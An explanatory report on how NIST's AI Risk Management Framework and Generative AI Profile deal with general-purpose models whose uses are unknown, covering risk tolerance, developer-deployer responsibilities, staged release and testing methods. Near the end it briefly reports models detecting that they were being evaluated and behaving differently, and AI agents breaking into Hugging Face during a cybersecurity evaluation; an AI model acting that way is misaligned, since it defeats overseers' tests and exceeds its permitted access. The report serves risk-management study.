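# How NIST's AI risk guidance handles general-purpose models whose uses are not known in advance

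## What NIST published and why unknown uses are a problem for it

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tests and standards for industry and government. It is not a regulator, and its guidance on artificial intelligence is voluntary unless a contract or law requires a company to follow it.

NIST's general guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework), released in January 2023 for any organisation that designs, builds, deploys or uses AI. In July 2024 NIST added a companion (the Profile) for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. In both documents NIST treats risk as something that depends on where and how people use a system. This works well enough for a program that reads X-rays or screens job applications, but less well for a general-purpose model (NIST's term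 is "foundation model"), which a company, the developer, trains on broad data and releases for other people to put to many different uses. The developer often cannot know what those uses will be.

### The Framework

NIST wrote the Framework because Congress, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, directed it to produce a resource for managing the risks of AI, according to the Framework's *Executive Summary* (2023). The work took 18 months, during which NIST held three workshops and released two drafts for comment. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed, according to the *AI Risk Management Framework* page in NIST's online resource centre.

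NIST calls its guidance "use-case agnostic", meaning that it doesn't assume a particular use, so a bank and a hospital can both work from it. But each still has to specify its own use before it can apply most of the guidance.

The section *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. NIST adapted this definition from existing risk management standards and gives no formula for combining the two parts. The consequences can affect individuals, groups, organisations, society or the environment, and the people affected need not be users of the system.

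The working part of the document is the *AI RMF Core* (2023), where NIST sorts the activities of risk management into four functions:

- Govern concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its culture, its dealings with suppliers, and who answers for what. It runs through the other three functions.
- Map establishes the context. The organisation works out what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting, and what could go wrong there.
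- Measure is the testing and tracking of the risks that Map has turned up, before release and regularly afterwards.
- Manage is the response. The organisation decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and keeps watching them.

Each function has categories and subcategories with numbers such as Map 1.1. NIST does not intend them as a checklist. An organisation may pick among them or take them in almost any order, though NIST expects most to set up Govern first and then begin with Map. NIST also writes that adopting the Framework will not by itself change an organisation's culture or give it the right incentives.

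### The Profile

NIST uses "profile" to mean a version of the Framework adapted to one setting, application or technology, based on the user's needs, resources and tolerance for risk. Some profiles concern a single setting, such as the one on critical infrastructure for which NIST released a concept note in April 2026 (announced on its main Framework page, *AI Risk Management Framework*). Generative AI spans many settings, since the same language model can be used in a bank, a school and a hospital. NIST therefore made the Profile, in full *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), "cross-sectoral", meaning that it covers activities common to many sectors.

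President Biden ordered NIST to write the Profile in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. NIST took advice from a public working group that kept to four topics: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and content provenance (records of where a piece of content came from). Most of the Profile is suggested actions, which are numbered, voluntary steps that NIST groups under the Framework's subcategories. These actions mainly cover the same four topics, and NIST left some subcategories for later.

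Before the actions, NIST lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. It included only risks for which it saw empirical evidence at the time. In a footnote, it also offers an optional way to group them, adapted in part from a British government report on advanced AI. The last column below uses that grouping.

| Risk, as NIST labels it | What it covers | Group |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Information or Capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Misuse |
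| Confabulation | False content that a model presents with confidence | Model |
| Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content | Incitement, threats, advice on self-harm or crime | Model |
| Data Privacy | Leaks of personal data, or correct guesses at it | All three |
| Environmental Impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models | Societal |
| Harmful Bias or Homogenization | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups or languages, overly uniform output | Model |
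| Human-AI Configuration | Over-reliance on a system, undue aversion to it, emotional entanglement with it | Misuse |
| Information Integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale | Misuse |
| Information Security | Help for hackers, and new weak points in the AI systems themselves | Misuse |
| Intellectual Property | Copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets | Societal |
| Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content | Child sexual abuse material, intimate images of adults without their consent | Misuse |
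| Value Chain and Component Integration | Outside data, models or software that nobody has vetted or can trace | Model |

Half of the 12 fall wholly or partly under misuse, meaning they depend on what people do with a model after its developer releases it. The last row, on the value chain, also matters. The value chain is the sequence of suppliers, developers, deployers and users through which a model reaches its use. NIST observes that because foundation models are hard to train, a small number of them are reused very widely, and that when something goes wrong in a product with many outside parts, it may be difficult to trace the fault to any one of them.

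NIST also distinguishes three levels at which a risk can exist: the model or system itself, an application (one specific use), and the ecosystem beyond any single system or organisation. NIST's example of an ecosystem risk is the "algorithmic monoculture": if many employers or lenders rely on the same model for their decisions, they can all fail in the same way at once. No employer would find that risk by examining its own use. A developer might not find it either, unless it knew how many customers were using the model to make the same kind of decision.

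### Where the missing context does its damage

NIST defines risk by likelihood and severity, and both change with the use. For example, NIST notes that confabulated content can be what the user wants in images, audio and video. In a tool that summarises patients' records, a confident falsehood could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The same model could power both an entertainment app and a hospital tool. NIST acknowledges that the total effect of confabulation is hard to estimate because its downstream impacts vary so widely.

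To estimate the overall risk from its model, a developer would have to list the uses, estimate how common each one is, and judge how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. Laboratory tests give some information about how often the model errs on the test questions, but none about how many hospitals will adopt it or whether a doctor there will check its output.

The same gap affects the Framework's procedure, because much of what follows Map depends on it. NIST writes that the outcomes of Map "are the basis for the measure and manage functions". Of the Framework's 13 subcategories on evaluating a system for trustworthiness, eight contain the phrase "as identified in the map function", including those on safety, security, privacy and bias. Another calls for measuring performance under conditions similar to those of deployment. NIST also expects an organisation that has completed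 Map to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead with the system. A developer with little idea of the uses can still complete Map, but it will then be testing against a short list of guesses, so a good result will mean less.

NIST was aware of this when it wrote the Framework. *Framing Risk* says that organisations that develop an AI system "often will not have information about how the system may be ...". The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to a particular use, has that information, but NIST warns that it may not recognise that its use carries different risks from those the developer considered. The developer may also not disclose how it measured risk, or may have used methods that do not match the deployer's. In that passage, NIST responds that everyone involved shares responsibility for a trustworthy system, but it does not specify who should do what.

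NIST does ask organisations to consider uses beyond the intended one and to repeat Map as circumstances change, so it does not expect them to know every use at the outset. This helps with uses that somebody has imagined or already noticed. Some risks also depend less on context than others. If a model gives anyone who asks working instructions for a nerve agent, its developer can recognise the danger without knowing who the users will be. NIST writes that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. Unknown uses cause the most difficulty with faults that are harmless in most settings but serious in a few, such as confabulation and bias, two of the most familiar faults of language models.

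Risk tolerance, by which NIST means an organisation's readiness to bear risk to reach its aims, is also hard to set when uses are unknown. The Framework prescribes no level of tolerance. Where no law or industry guideline sets one, the organisation should define a reasonable level itself and can then use the Framework to manage risks against it. But NIST also says that tolerance is highly specific to the use. A rate of wrong answers that is acceptable in a quiz game would be intolerable in a program that calculates drug doses, and it is unclear what rate a developer should accept for a model that may be used in both.

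NIST concedes that, to the extent that such questions stay unresolved, there may be contexts in which a risk management framework is "not yet readily applicable". General-purpose models fit this description closely, although NIST was not writing about them in particular and did not say that the Framework fails for them. In one of the safety subcategories, NIST asks the organisation to show that the risk remaining in a system does not exceed the organisation's tolerance. A developer that can state neither quantity for most uses cannot show that. It also cannot assume that an unmeasured risk is low, because NIST notes that a risk nobody can measure properly may be high or low.

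The difficulty remains in the Profile, which NIST wrote a year and a half later with foundation models in view. The Profile says that some risks of generative AI are unknown, and that others are known but hard to estimate because the users, uses, inputs and outputs vary so much. The estimates are worse because outsiders can see little of the training data and AI measurement is immature. The Profile does add the distinction between levels, which allows a developer to work on faults in the model and leave the risks of an application to whoever builds it, provided that the two share what they know.

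### The two documents since 2025

The Framework and the Profile have different legal origins. NIST wrote the Profile under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. It wrote the Framework under the 2020 act, which the revocation did not affect. NIST withdrew neither document and still presented both on its main page in June 2026.

In July 2025, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion", and climate change from the Framework. The recommendation is in the plan's section on free speech and American values, and does not address general-purpose models or unknown uses.

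The White House recommendation could indirectly affect how the Framework handles unforeseen uses. The most likely candidates for removal include the Govern category on workforce diversity and the Map subcategory on demographic diversity among the people who establish context. NIST says it wants varied teams partly because people with different backgrounds are more likely to question each other's assumptions about what a system is for, and so to notice emerging risks. This is one of the Framework's few ways to find uses that the developer did not foresee. NIST could keep the advice and change the wording, so the effect will depend on the drafting. The recommendation did not name the Profile, although false and misleading content and environmental impacts are two of the Profile's 12 risks.

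By June 2026 NIST's main page carried a notice that the revision was under way, and in August its resource centre still had version 1.0 under a similar notice. As of early December 2026 there was no sign of a finished revision among NIST's publications. Some websites describe a "version 2.0", but NIST's own pages do not support this. Under the numbering rules in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the first number changes only with a major revision, and a minor one would be 1.1. Removing references to three subjects seems more like a minor revision, though NIST may do more. It had already planned a formal review, with outside input, by 2028.

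In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Agencies have followed the order unevenly, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). NIST's topic page on AI, which dates from 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In NIST's recent publications, "SI" therefore refers to ordinary AI systems and does not imply superhuman abilities.

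In May 2026 NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants on how to handle incidents that involve AI, and it published the findings that autumn. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced them, came out almost four years after the Framework. Its areas for future work include clarifying how model developers, deployers and users should coordinate and which responsibilities belong to each.

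## Establishing the context and dividing responsibility before release

Before a release, a developer and a deployer face much the same questions: what the model is for, how much risk is acceptable, on what terms to offer or adopt it, and what each needs from the other. The developer knows how it trained the model and how the model performs on tests, while the deployer knows its staff, its customers, and the consequences of a wrong answer in its setting.

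### Intended uses and foreseeable misuse

In the first step, Map 1.1, NIST wants an organisation to understand and document a system's purposes, users, settings and relevant laws, along with the assumptions behind them. The Profile adds four suggested actions for generative AI.

MP-1.1-001 suggests that a statement of purpose consider whether the use is internal or external, whether its scope is narrow or broad, whether anyone will fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data), and which outside data it will draw on. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' records can answer precisely that the use is internal and narrow and that the data are its own. The developer of a general-purpose model can answer that the use is external and broad and that customers may fine-tune the model, but this rules out almost no uses.

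Under MP-1.1-002, the organisation documents the "expected and acceptable" context of use with help from experts in the field concerned. A developer has to guess which uses to expect, and its best evidence is usually how people used its earlier models. That evidence is weakest for tasks the earlier models couldn't do well. But the developer can say which uses are acceptable without predicting anything. For example, it can state that it has not tested the model on drug doses and does not support that use, whether or not anyone was planning it.

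The other two actions concern misuse. MP-1.1-003 is to make a plan for measuring risks, which may cover past incidents, foreseeable misuse and "off-label use", a medical term for prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators have not approved. MP-1.1-004 is to record foreseeable illegal uses that exceed the organisation's risk tolerance. A developer can do much of this alone, because fraud and child sexual abuse material are illegal whoever the customer is. In GV-1.3-004, NIST also suggests asking outside communities which uses they would find unacceptable, which should lengthen the list. But only the deployer is likely to think of misuse specific to its workplace, such as staff relying on a summary when nobody has time to check it.

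NIST marks each subcategory in the Profile with the kinds of work it concerns, and for Map 1.1 it lists only "AI Deployment". A developer could take this as a reason to skip all four actions. Its customers would then receive a model with no stated limits, and each would have to work out what the developer intended.

The Profile also has no generative AI actions for Map 3.3 in the Framework, which is about specifying the system's "targeted application scope", or for Map 3.5, which is about human oversight. A developer deciding how wide a scope to claim for its model therefore has only NIST's general guidance, which is better suited to a product with one purpose.

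### Risk tolerance and the decision to go ahead

Each organisation has to turn its own risk tolerance into criteria it can check. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds, for which it gives no numbers, and review them when making the "go"/"no-go" decision on deployment. In GV-1.3-007, it suggests making a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk.

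A developer can set thresholds for what its model does, such as how often it gives useful help to someone asking about nerve agents. For the most dangerous capabilities, NIST recommends writing the test plan before development begins (GV-1.3-003). A developer can also set a maximum error rate on a standard summarising test, but not a threshold for the harm those errors cause, because the harm depends on numbers that only the deployer has.

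Suppose, for example, a model puts a false statement in 2% of the summaries it writes, and a hospital uses it to summarize 1,000 pat
records a day. Doctors read the summaries while preparing for appointments, with the full record open, and catch 90% of the faulty ones. Of those they miss, 5% lead to a change in treatment. Later, staff start using the same summaries for hurried handovers between shifts, where they catch only half of the faulty ones.

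| | Preparing for appointments | Hurried handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries a day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with a false statement | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty summaries a day | 20 | 20 |
| Share that staff catch | 90% | 50% |
| Faulty summaries missed a day | 2 | 10 |
| Share of those missed that change treatment | 5% | 5% |
| Changes in treatment a year | about 36 | about 180 |

The model's error rate is the same in both columns, so a developer with a 2% threshold would approve it for both. The developer could have measured that rate if its test records resembled the hospital's, but it could not have calculated the last row, which also depends on the hospital's number of summaries, the share of errors its staff catch and the share that change treatment. To bring the handovers back down to 36 cases a year by improving the model alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 2% to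 0.4%. The hospital could get the same result by restoring the old checks.

A better model would not necessarily help. NIST warns that as generative AI becomes more reliable, people may come to rely on it too much. Suppose the developer halves the error rate to 1%, and doctors preparing for appointments then read less carefully, catching 70% of faulty summaries instead of 90%. The hospital would miss three of its 10 faulty summaries a day, leading to about 55 changes in treatment a year, more than with the worse model.

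These figures don't account for the mistakes people make when they write summaries by hand. If those mistakes led to 200 wrong treatments a year, the hospital might reasonably accept the model even for handovers. NIST observes in a footnote on bias that the idea of harm presumes some baseline that the AI makes worse. A developer doesn't know that baseline either, and it will differ between a well-staffed hospital and one where nobody had time to write summaries.

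The hospital and the developer also have different options for halting use. The hospital can decide in advance to stop using summaries at handovers if an audit finds that staff catch fewer than, say, 80% of the errors, while still using them for appointments. A developer that withdraws the model stops every use, including those that were going well. It might be able to cut off one customer, but only if it knows which customer has the problem.

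### Release and acceptable use

After weighing the risks, a developer has to choose how to release the model. MG-1.3-001 applies mainly to risks within the organisation's tolerance. NIST suggests documenting the trade-offs and considering different approaches to release in light of the model's projected uses. If a risk exceeds the tolerance, the organisation should reduce, transfer or avoid it.

NIST gives the example of a staged release, in which the developer offers the model to a few users first and widens access as it learns more. This is one of the more promising suggestions in the Profile for general-purpose models, because it replaces some of the guessing with observation while few people are at risk. How well it works depends on who the early users are. A group of researchers and software companies will reveal little about handovers on a busy hospital ward. NIST also gives no criteria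 for moving from one stage to the next, so a developer under commercial pressure could go through the stages on a fixed timetable and learn very little. The developer would do better to write down beforehand what it needs to see before widening access and what would make it stop the release.

A deployer can do something similar. The hospital could try the summaries on one ward before extending them to the rest. It would then observe the actual use, whereas the developer's early customers may never use the model that way.

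Acceptable use policies let a developer set limits on uses it cannot foresee. NIST suggests that these policies be transparent, address illegal uses (GV-1.4-002), and include criteria for the kinds of queries an application should refuse (GV-3.2-003). For example, a developer can forbid medical uses that a clinician does not review, even if it does not know whether any hospital will buy the model.

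Restrictions on use are harder to enforce when a request does not show how the output will be used. A request for help with ransomware may be recognisable from the text alone, but a request to summarise a patient's record looks the same whether a doctor will spend ten minutes or ten seconds on the result. Unless somebody supplies that information, the model cannot refuse the dangerous case without also refusing the harmless one. The hospital can make its own rule, such as requiring staff to open the record before using a summary at a handover, and its managers can see whether staff follow it.

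### Contracts, supplier checks and model documentation

Neither organisation needs to know everything if they share enough information with each other. Most of NIST's advice on this is in Govern 6.1 and 6.2, which cover third parties, and is written largely from the point of view of an organisation buying or adopting someone else's system.

Such an organisation can start by checking its suppliers. NIST suggests assessing them based on the use case (GV-6.1-005), looking up vendors and tools in databases of incidents and vulnerabilities (GV-6.1-009), and keeping a list of approved suppliers and technologies. The checks should also cover products with embedded generative AI, because a hospital may buy its record system from a software company that has added another firm's model. The hospital may then have no contract with the model's developer and have to rely on the software company for information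 about the model.

GV-6.1-004 covers contract terms on ownership of content, usage rights, quality standards, security and content provenance. GV-6.1-006 adds a right for the buyer to evaluate the supplier's processes. In GV-6.2-007, NIST suggests that contracts assign liability and responsibility for incidents and for changes to the system over time, and that the buyer request notification of serious incidents. It also warns against arbitrary termination of critical services. A hospital that has reorganised its work around a model could be harmed if the supplier suddenly withdrew it, even for safety reasons.

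Contracts have two weaknesses in managing unknown uses. First, they can shift the cost of harm without reducing the harm. If the software company agreed to compensate the hospital for every wrong treatment, the hospital's finances would be safer, but there would still be about 180 cases a year. Second, the terms NIST lists would give the hospital a good deal of information about its supplier but would not require the hospital to tell the supplier that staff have begun using the summaries at handovers. A developer can ask for such a term, but customers often regard how they use a model as confidential, and a large customer may be able to refuse.

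A developer can give every customer the same documentation, which costs less than negotiating a contract with each one. NIST suggests in MG-3.1-005 that organisations review the system cards and model cards of third-party models, in which developers describe a model or a complete system, its tests and its known limits. In MS-2.9-002, NIST lists details to document, including the proposed use, the assumptions and limitations, the evaluation data and any fine-tuning.

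A model card would help the hospital most if the developer stated in it what kind of records were used to measure the 2% and what counted as a false statement. If the test used tidy discharge letters and the hospital's records are full of abbreviations and scanned faxes, the hospital should not rely on the figure. The card cannot give the share of errors that this hospital's doctors will catch. A careful developer could say so in the card and tell customers to measure that share themselves.

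### What follows when each organisation chooses its own actions

The Profile contains 212 suggested actions. NIST states that not all of them apply to everyone, and that an action relevant to developers may not be relevant to deployers. Each organisation decides which ones apply to it based on its circumstances and how it uses generative AI.

A clinic with 12 staff does not need a plan for testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and a developer cannot run a hospital's staff training. Companies divide the work in many different ways, and a single company may train a model, adapt it and sell the finished product, so a fixed assignment of 212 actions to two roles would often be wrong.

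But under this approach, two organisations can both act in good faith and still leave an action undone. In the invented example, the developer may consider the catch rate the deployer's responsibility, while the hospital assumes that its supplier tested the product for clinical use. Both can say that they considered the Profile and applied the actions relevant to them, yet nobody will have measured the catch rate, which made the difference between 36 cases and 180. NIST's labels for each subcategory don't settle which organisation is responsible, because they name kinds of work rather than companies, and NIST adds that a given label may not apply to every action under it.

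NIST comes closest to closing this gap in its advice on contracts, where it suggests clearly assigning responsibility for incidents. It does not suggest doing this for all the Profile's actions. Govern 2.1 in the Framework covers roles and responsibilities, but only those of people and teams within one organisation. A developer and a large customer could go through the actions together and record who is responsible for each, including those that both had planned to leave out. This would be slow, and a developer with thousands of customers could do it with only a few. For the rest, it could publish a list of the actions it will take, so that customers would at least know what remained for them. Some organisations have asked NIST for a clearer division of responsibility.

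### Models with no deployer in between

All of this assumes that an organisation stands between the developer and the person using the model, but there may be none with consumer chatbots and downloadable models.

A company that trains a model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is formally both developer and deployer. It can nominally carry out the deployer's actions, but it lacks a separate deployer's knowledge of how the model will be used. Users decide what the chatbot is for, often from one message to the next. The same person may ask for a recipe, then advice on a tenancy dispute, then the meaning of a blood test. NIST cites studies that found people disclose mental health problems to chatbots and react badly to unhelpful replies when they are in distress. No hospital or clinic chose that use, set a risk tolerance for it or trained anyone to supervise it.

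NIST's definition of "AI actors", borrowed from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes individuals who operate AI. A chatbot's user therefore shares responsibility in principle, but someone worried about a blood test is not going to document the context of use or review a model card. The company has to build what protection it can into the product, through refusals, warnings, questions about the user's situation and a way to report problems. It can also try to learn more about its users by "discouraging anonymous use", which NIST lists among its governance tools. That would provide some context but reduce privacy, and it could deter people who ask a chatbot about their health because they can do so anonymously.

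Consumer chatbots can also undo the division of work when there is a deployer. A doctor who pastes a patient's record into a chatbot on a personal phone bypasses the hospital's supplier checks, its contract and its rule about handovers. A list of approved tools makes clear that this is forbidden, but the hospital may never find out.

Developers have even less control over downloadable models. A developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. NIST includes the availability of weights among the characteristics that affect risk, and it says that organisations can apply their standard controls to open-source models as well as proprietary ones. This is reasonable advice for a hospital that downloads a model, because the hospital can test it, restrict its use and supervise the staff. But there may be no supplier to sign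 a service agreement or send notice of a serious incident, and the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model.

If the person who downloads the model is acting alone, nobody does even the hospital's part of the work. The developer can attach a licence that prohibits certain uses, but it doesn't see any requests, so it cannot tell whether anyone complies. The user can also fine-tune the model, which may weaken its safeguards. NIST expressly includes open-source models in MG-2.4-001, which covers communication plans for deactivating a system. Under such a plan, a developer could announce that a model is unsafe and explain the alternatives, but it could not remove the copies people already have.

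Much more depends on the decision to release an open-weight model. If a developer only hosts a model, it can correct a bad guess about the model's uses by changing a filter or withdrawing access, but publishing the weights is close to irreversible. Staged release is especially valuable here because the developer can first offer the model through its own servers, watch what people do with it, and publish the weights only if it would accept those uses without being able to intervene. Even then, some people will wait for the weights because they want to do something the hosted version would not allow.

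### Sector profiles as a source of context

Because the Profile covers all sectors, it cannot go into much detail about the checks a hospital needs or the failures a power station can tolerate. A profile for a single sector can include such details, which would give a developer some idea of what customers in that sector require before any of them has bought the model.

NIST's plan for critical infrastructure is the current example. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated 7 April 2026, is two pages long and contains no suggested actions. It describes a profile that would point infrastructure operators towards specific risk management practices, and then help them communicate their requirements to developers and others in the supply chain. This would partly make up for the one-sided flow of information in Govern 6. An operator who struggles to explain to a software company what "reliable"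 means in a water treatment plant could use the profile's vocabulary, and the developer would hear the same requirements from many customers.

Some of those requirements will be hard for a general-purpose model to meet. Sheh and Stanley mention deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation (getting worse gradually instead of failing all at once) and fail-safe operation. A language model that may answer the same question differently each time would have difficulty meeting the first requirement unless the operator confined it to a minor role or added fixed checks around it. The note does not discuss general-purpose models as such. Several of its examples, such as robots with redundant safety systems and models that incorporate the laws of physics, are closer to purpose-built engineering, although it also includes AI agents that respond to cyberattacks.

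The context it supplies will also be fairly general, because the planned profile is for all critical infrastructure sectors, which in the United States include healthcare as well as energy and water. None of the note's examples concerns patients' records, so the hospital might learn how to state its requirements without learning what they should be. But Sheh and Stanley ask for current and emerging uses of AI in infrastructure, and for gaps in existing guidance, so the eventual profile may be more specific. At the end of September 2026 NIST still listed the concept note under the Framework, and by early December there was no sign of a draft.

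Sector regulators can supply context too, and they have more power to make companies use it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its framework for bank examiners lists the activities it is meant for, including credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and its first component is "Defined Purpose and Permitted Use" (OCC, 2026). It also covers human oversight and the risks from vendors. A developer that hopes to sell to banks can use the framework to see what examiners are likely to ask about its model, even if it doesn't yet know which banks will buy the model or how they will use it.

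## Testing, watching for new uses and responding

A developer can test a general-purpose model for months and learn little about a use that appears a year after release. In an appendix to the Profile, NIST acknowledges that the many ways people use and repurpose generative AI complicate measurement before release. It advises making the tests more like real use and continuing to check afterwards.

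### Why tests before release fall short

Developers mostly test models under laboratory conditions or on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method. NIST warns that the results may not carry over to real use, and gives professional licensing exams as an example. Passing one does not guarantee that a model is reliable in that profession, because it may lack the knowledge beyond the exam that a person who passes usually has.

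Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also change a model's answer. A benchmark typically words each question one way, while users word it in many ways and in very different settings. NIST expects this to widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance in use. It also says that harms that build up over years or across a whole economy are hard to estimate with current methods.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NIST staff, describes two further problems that arise after release. A model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, so one good answer proves little. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

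### Red-teaming, field tests and feedback

Until better methods exist, NIST suggests adding to laboratory tests with what it calls structured public feedback. Such feedback includes red-teaming, field testing, and consulting users and affected groups through surveys, focus groups and small studies.

A property company might license a model to draft letters to tenants, and its staff might later ask the model to rank applicants for flats, a use the developer never listed. A red team might find this use in advance, because its members can try whatever occurs to them. NIST notes that the quality of the results depends on the team's background and recommends including people who know the setting. A former letting agent would be more likely to try ranking applicants than a security engineer would. But red-teamers look for failures on purpose, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often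 a failure will happen in ordinary use. If they find no failures, they may not have thought of a use that would cause one.

Field testing is better for estimating how often something goes wrong, because it involves real users under conditions that resemble deployment. NIST says that tests with large groups can provide estimates of likelihood. But the organisers have to choose which conditions to imitate, and if they ask testers to draft letters, they won't see anyone use the model to rank applicants. Letting testers choose their own tasks helps only if the test is large. Suppose ranking applicants will eventually make up one in every 1,000 conversations. If testers behave exactly like future users, a test of 500 conversations has a 39% chance of including at least one such conversation. The developer would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance.

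Affected groups can describe consequences that users never see. An applicant rejected for a flat knows what losing it means, and a tenants' association may notice that a company has started rejecting a certain kind of applicant. But they may not know that a model was involved. Before release, affected groups can comment only on uses that they think of or that somebody describes to them.

### What NIST found in the ARIA pilot

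NIST has tried combining these methods in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST evaluated them through scripted prompts (which it calls model testing), red-teaming and field testing.

The applications were chatbots for three everyday tasks that stood in for more serious ones. One had to discuss a television series without spoilers, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. Another had to plan meals that respected dietary restrictions, which represented the risks of personalisation, such as bias. The third gave travel advice, to test whether it would confidently state falsehoods. For instance, red-teamers might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

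Seven annotators reviewed 508 dialogues, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier. The pilot report, NIST (2025), gives these example scores for three of the applications:

| | Travel advice | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
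| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST cautions against comparing the columns, because each is a different application with a different task. But the methods also disagree considerably within each column. Scripted prompts made the travel application look almost free of risk and the meal planner look far worse than it did with real users. There were only five prompts for travel, three for television and eight for meals, and some of the meal prompts were traps, such as a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better". The pilot therefore doesn't establish which method is most accurate, but it does suggest that a developer relying on any one of them could get a misleading result.

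In the field tests, users' ratings implied less risk than annotators' ratings for travel (1.67 against 3.06) and meals (2.03 against 3.56), but more for television (5.00 against 3.58). The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps are only suggestive. A traveller who doesn't know that a bus route is wrong can't report it, so a developer that waits for complaints will miss such errors.

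NIST chose all three of the pilot's tasks in advance, so the pilot was not mainly a search for unlisted uses. But it gave field testers a "free play" session on any topic before each task, and it asked red-teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the assigned scenario. A developer could easily copy both ideas.

A small group of testers can find many flaws in AI systems. In a red-teaming exercise connected with ARIA in October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems and found 139 new ways to break them, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The results were reportedly not published for political reasons, so deployers could not check their own products against them.

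NIST's more recent work starts from an organisation's own use of AI. In August 2026 NIST released a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, with a four-stage method for building a customised assessment. In September it released a manual on planning ARIA-style evaluations. These should help the property company once it has decided to rank applicants. A developer could apply them to uses it considers likely, but would still have to choose those uses itself.

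### Benchmarks for particular fields

Benchmarks remain popular because they are cheap to run and easy to repeat. In early 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation sought comments on draft guidance for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its aim as supporting valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations. Better evaluation practice makes scores more trustworthy, but a reproducible score on a general-knowledge benchmark reveals little about how a model treats applicants for flats.

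In March 2026, eighteen civil society organisations welcomed NIST's work but similarly asked for benchmarks specific to fields such as housing, lending, criminal justice and healthcare (National Fair Housing Alliance, *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, 2026). They also wanted civil rights principles to be explicit requirements, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that signed the letter. Their main concern was that the draft gave too little guidance on testing for discrimination, both in how a system treats people and in the outcomes it produces.

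This proposal would help with unknown uses because a developer could run a housing benchmark before any property company became a customer, and warn all its customers if the model did badly. Someone would still have to choose which fields to test, but those where errors do the most damage are fairly well known. The benchmark could not measure whether a ranking of applicants discriminates in practice, since that depends partly on who applies and on whether staff follow the model's order or use it only to sort the files.

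In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that addresses another weakness of benchmarks. Test questions often end up in training data, so a model may score well because it was trained on the answers. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform, called the AI Technology Evaluation, grades models on test sets that developers cannot see. The first evaluations cover models that process both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and video-based public safety, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST plans to add other subjects, including language processing. Secret test data make a score more trustworthy, but the score still applies only to the tasks in the test.

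Harm can also occur during testing, before a model is deployed. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

### Noticing a use nobody planned

Once a model is in use, the developer can learn of new uses from what people do with it, rather than having to imagine them all. A use that makes up one in 1,000 conversations will probably be missing from a small field test. A service with a million conversations a day will have about 1,000 examples of it daily, but they are difficult to recognise.

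Several suggested actions across the Profile address new uses. NIST does not say which company should carry out each one, but each requires information that only some companies have, which narrows the choice.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Who has the information |
|---|---|---|
| MP-4.1-008 | Re-evaluate risks when adapting a model to a new domain, and set up warnings for use in a domain where earlier assumptions may fail | The deployer knows about planned changes; whoever hosts the model can log requests |
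| MP-5.2-001 | Keep in regular contact with organisations downstream to find unanticipated impacts | Deployers, users and the people affected |
| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess another company's model after fine-tuning it, or for uses that initial testing did not cover | The developer knows what it tested; the deployer knows the new use |
| MS-2.5-006 | Review safeguards regularly, especially in novel circumstances, including the original reasons for calling the system safe | The developer for the model, the deployer for its own product |
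| MS-1.1-009 | Record risks that nobody can measure numerically, and explain why | Whoever ran or planned the tests |
| MG-2.3-001 | Keep response plans up to date for new uses and for ways of detecting them | The deployer sees the use; the developer can contact other customers |

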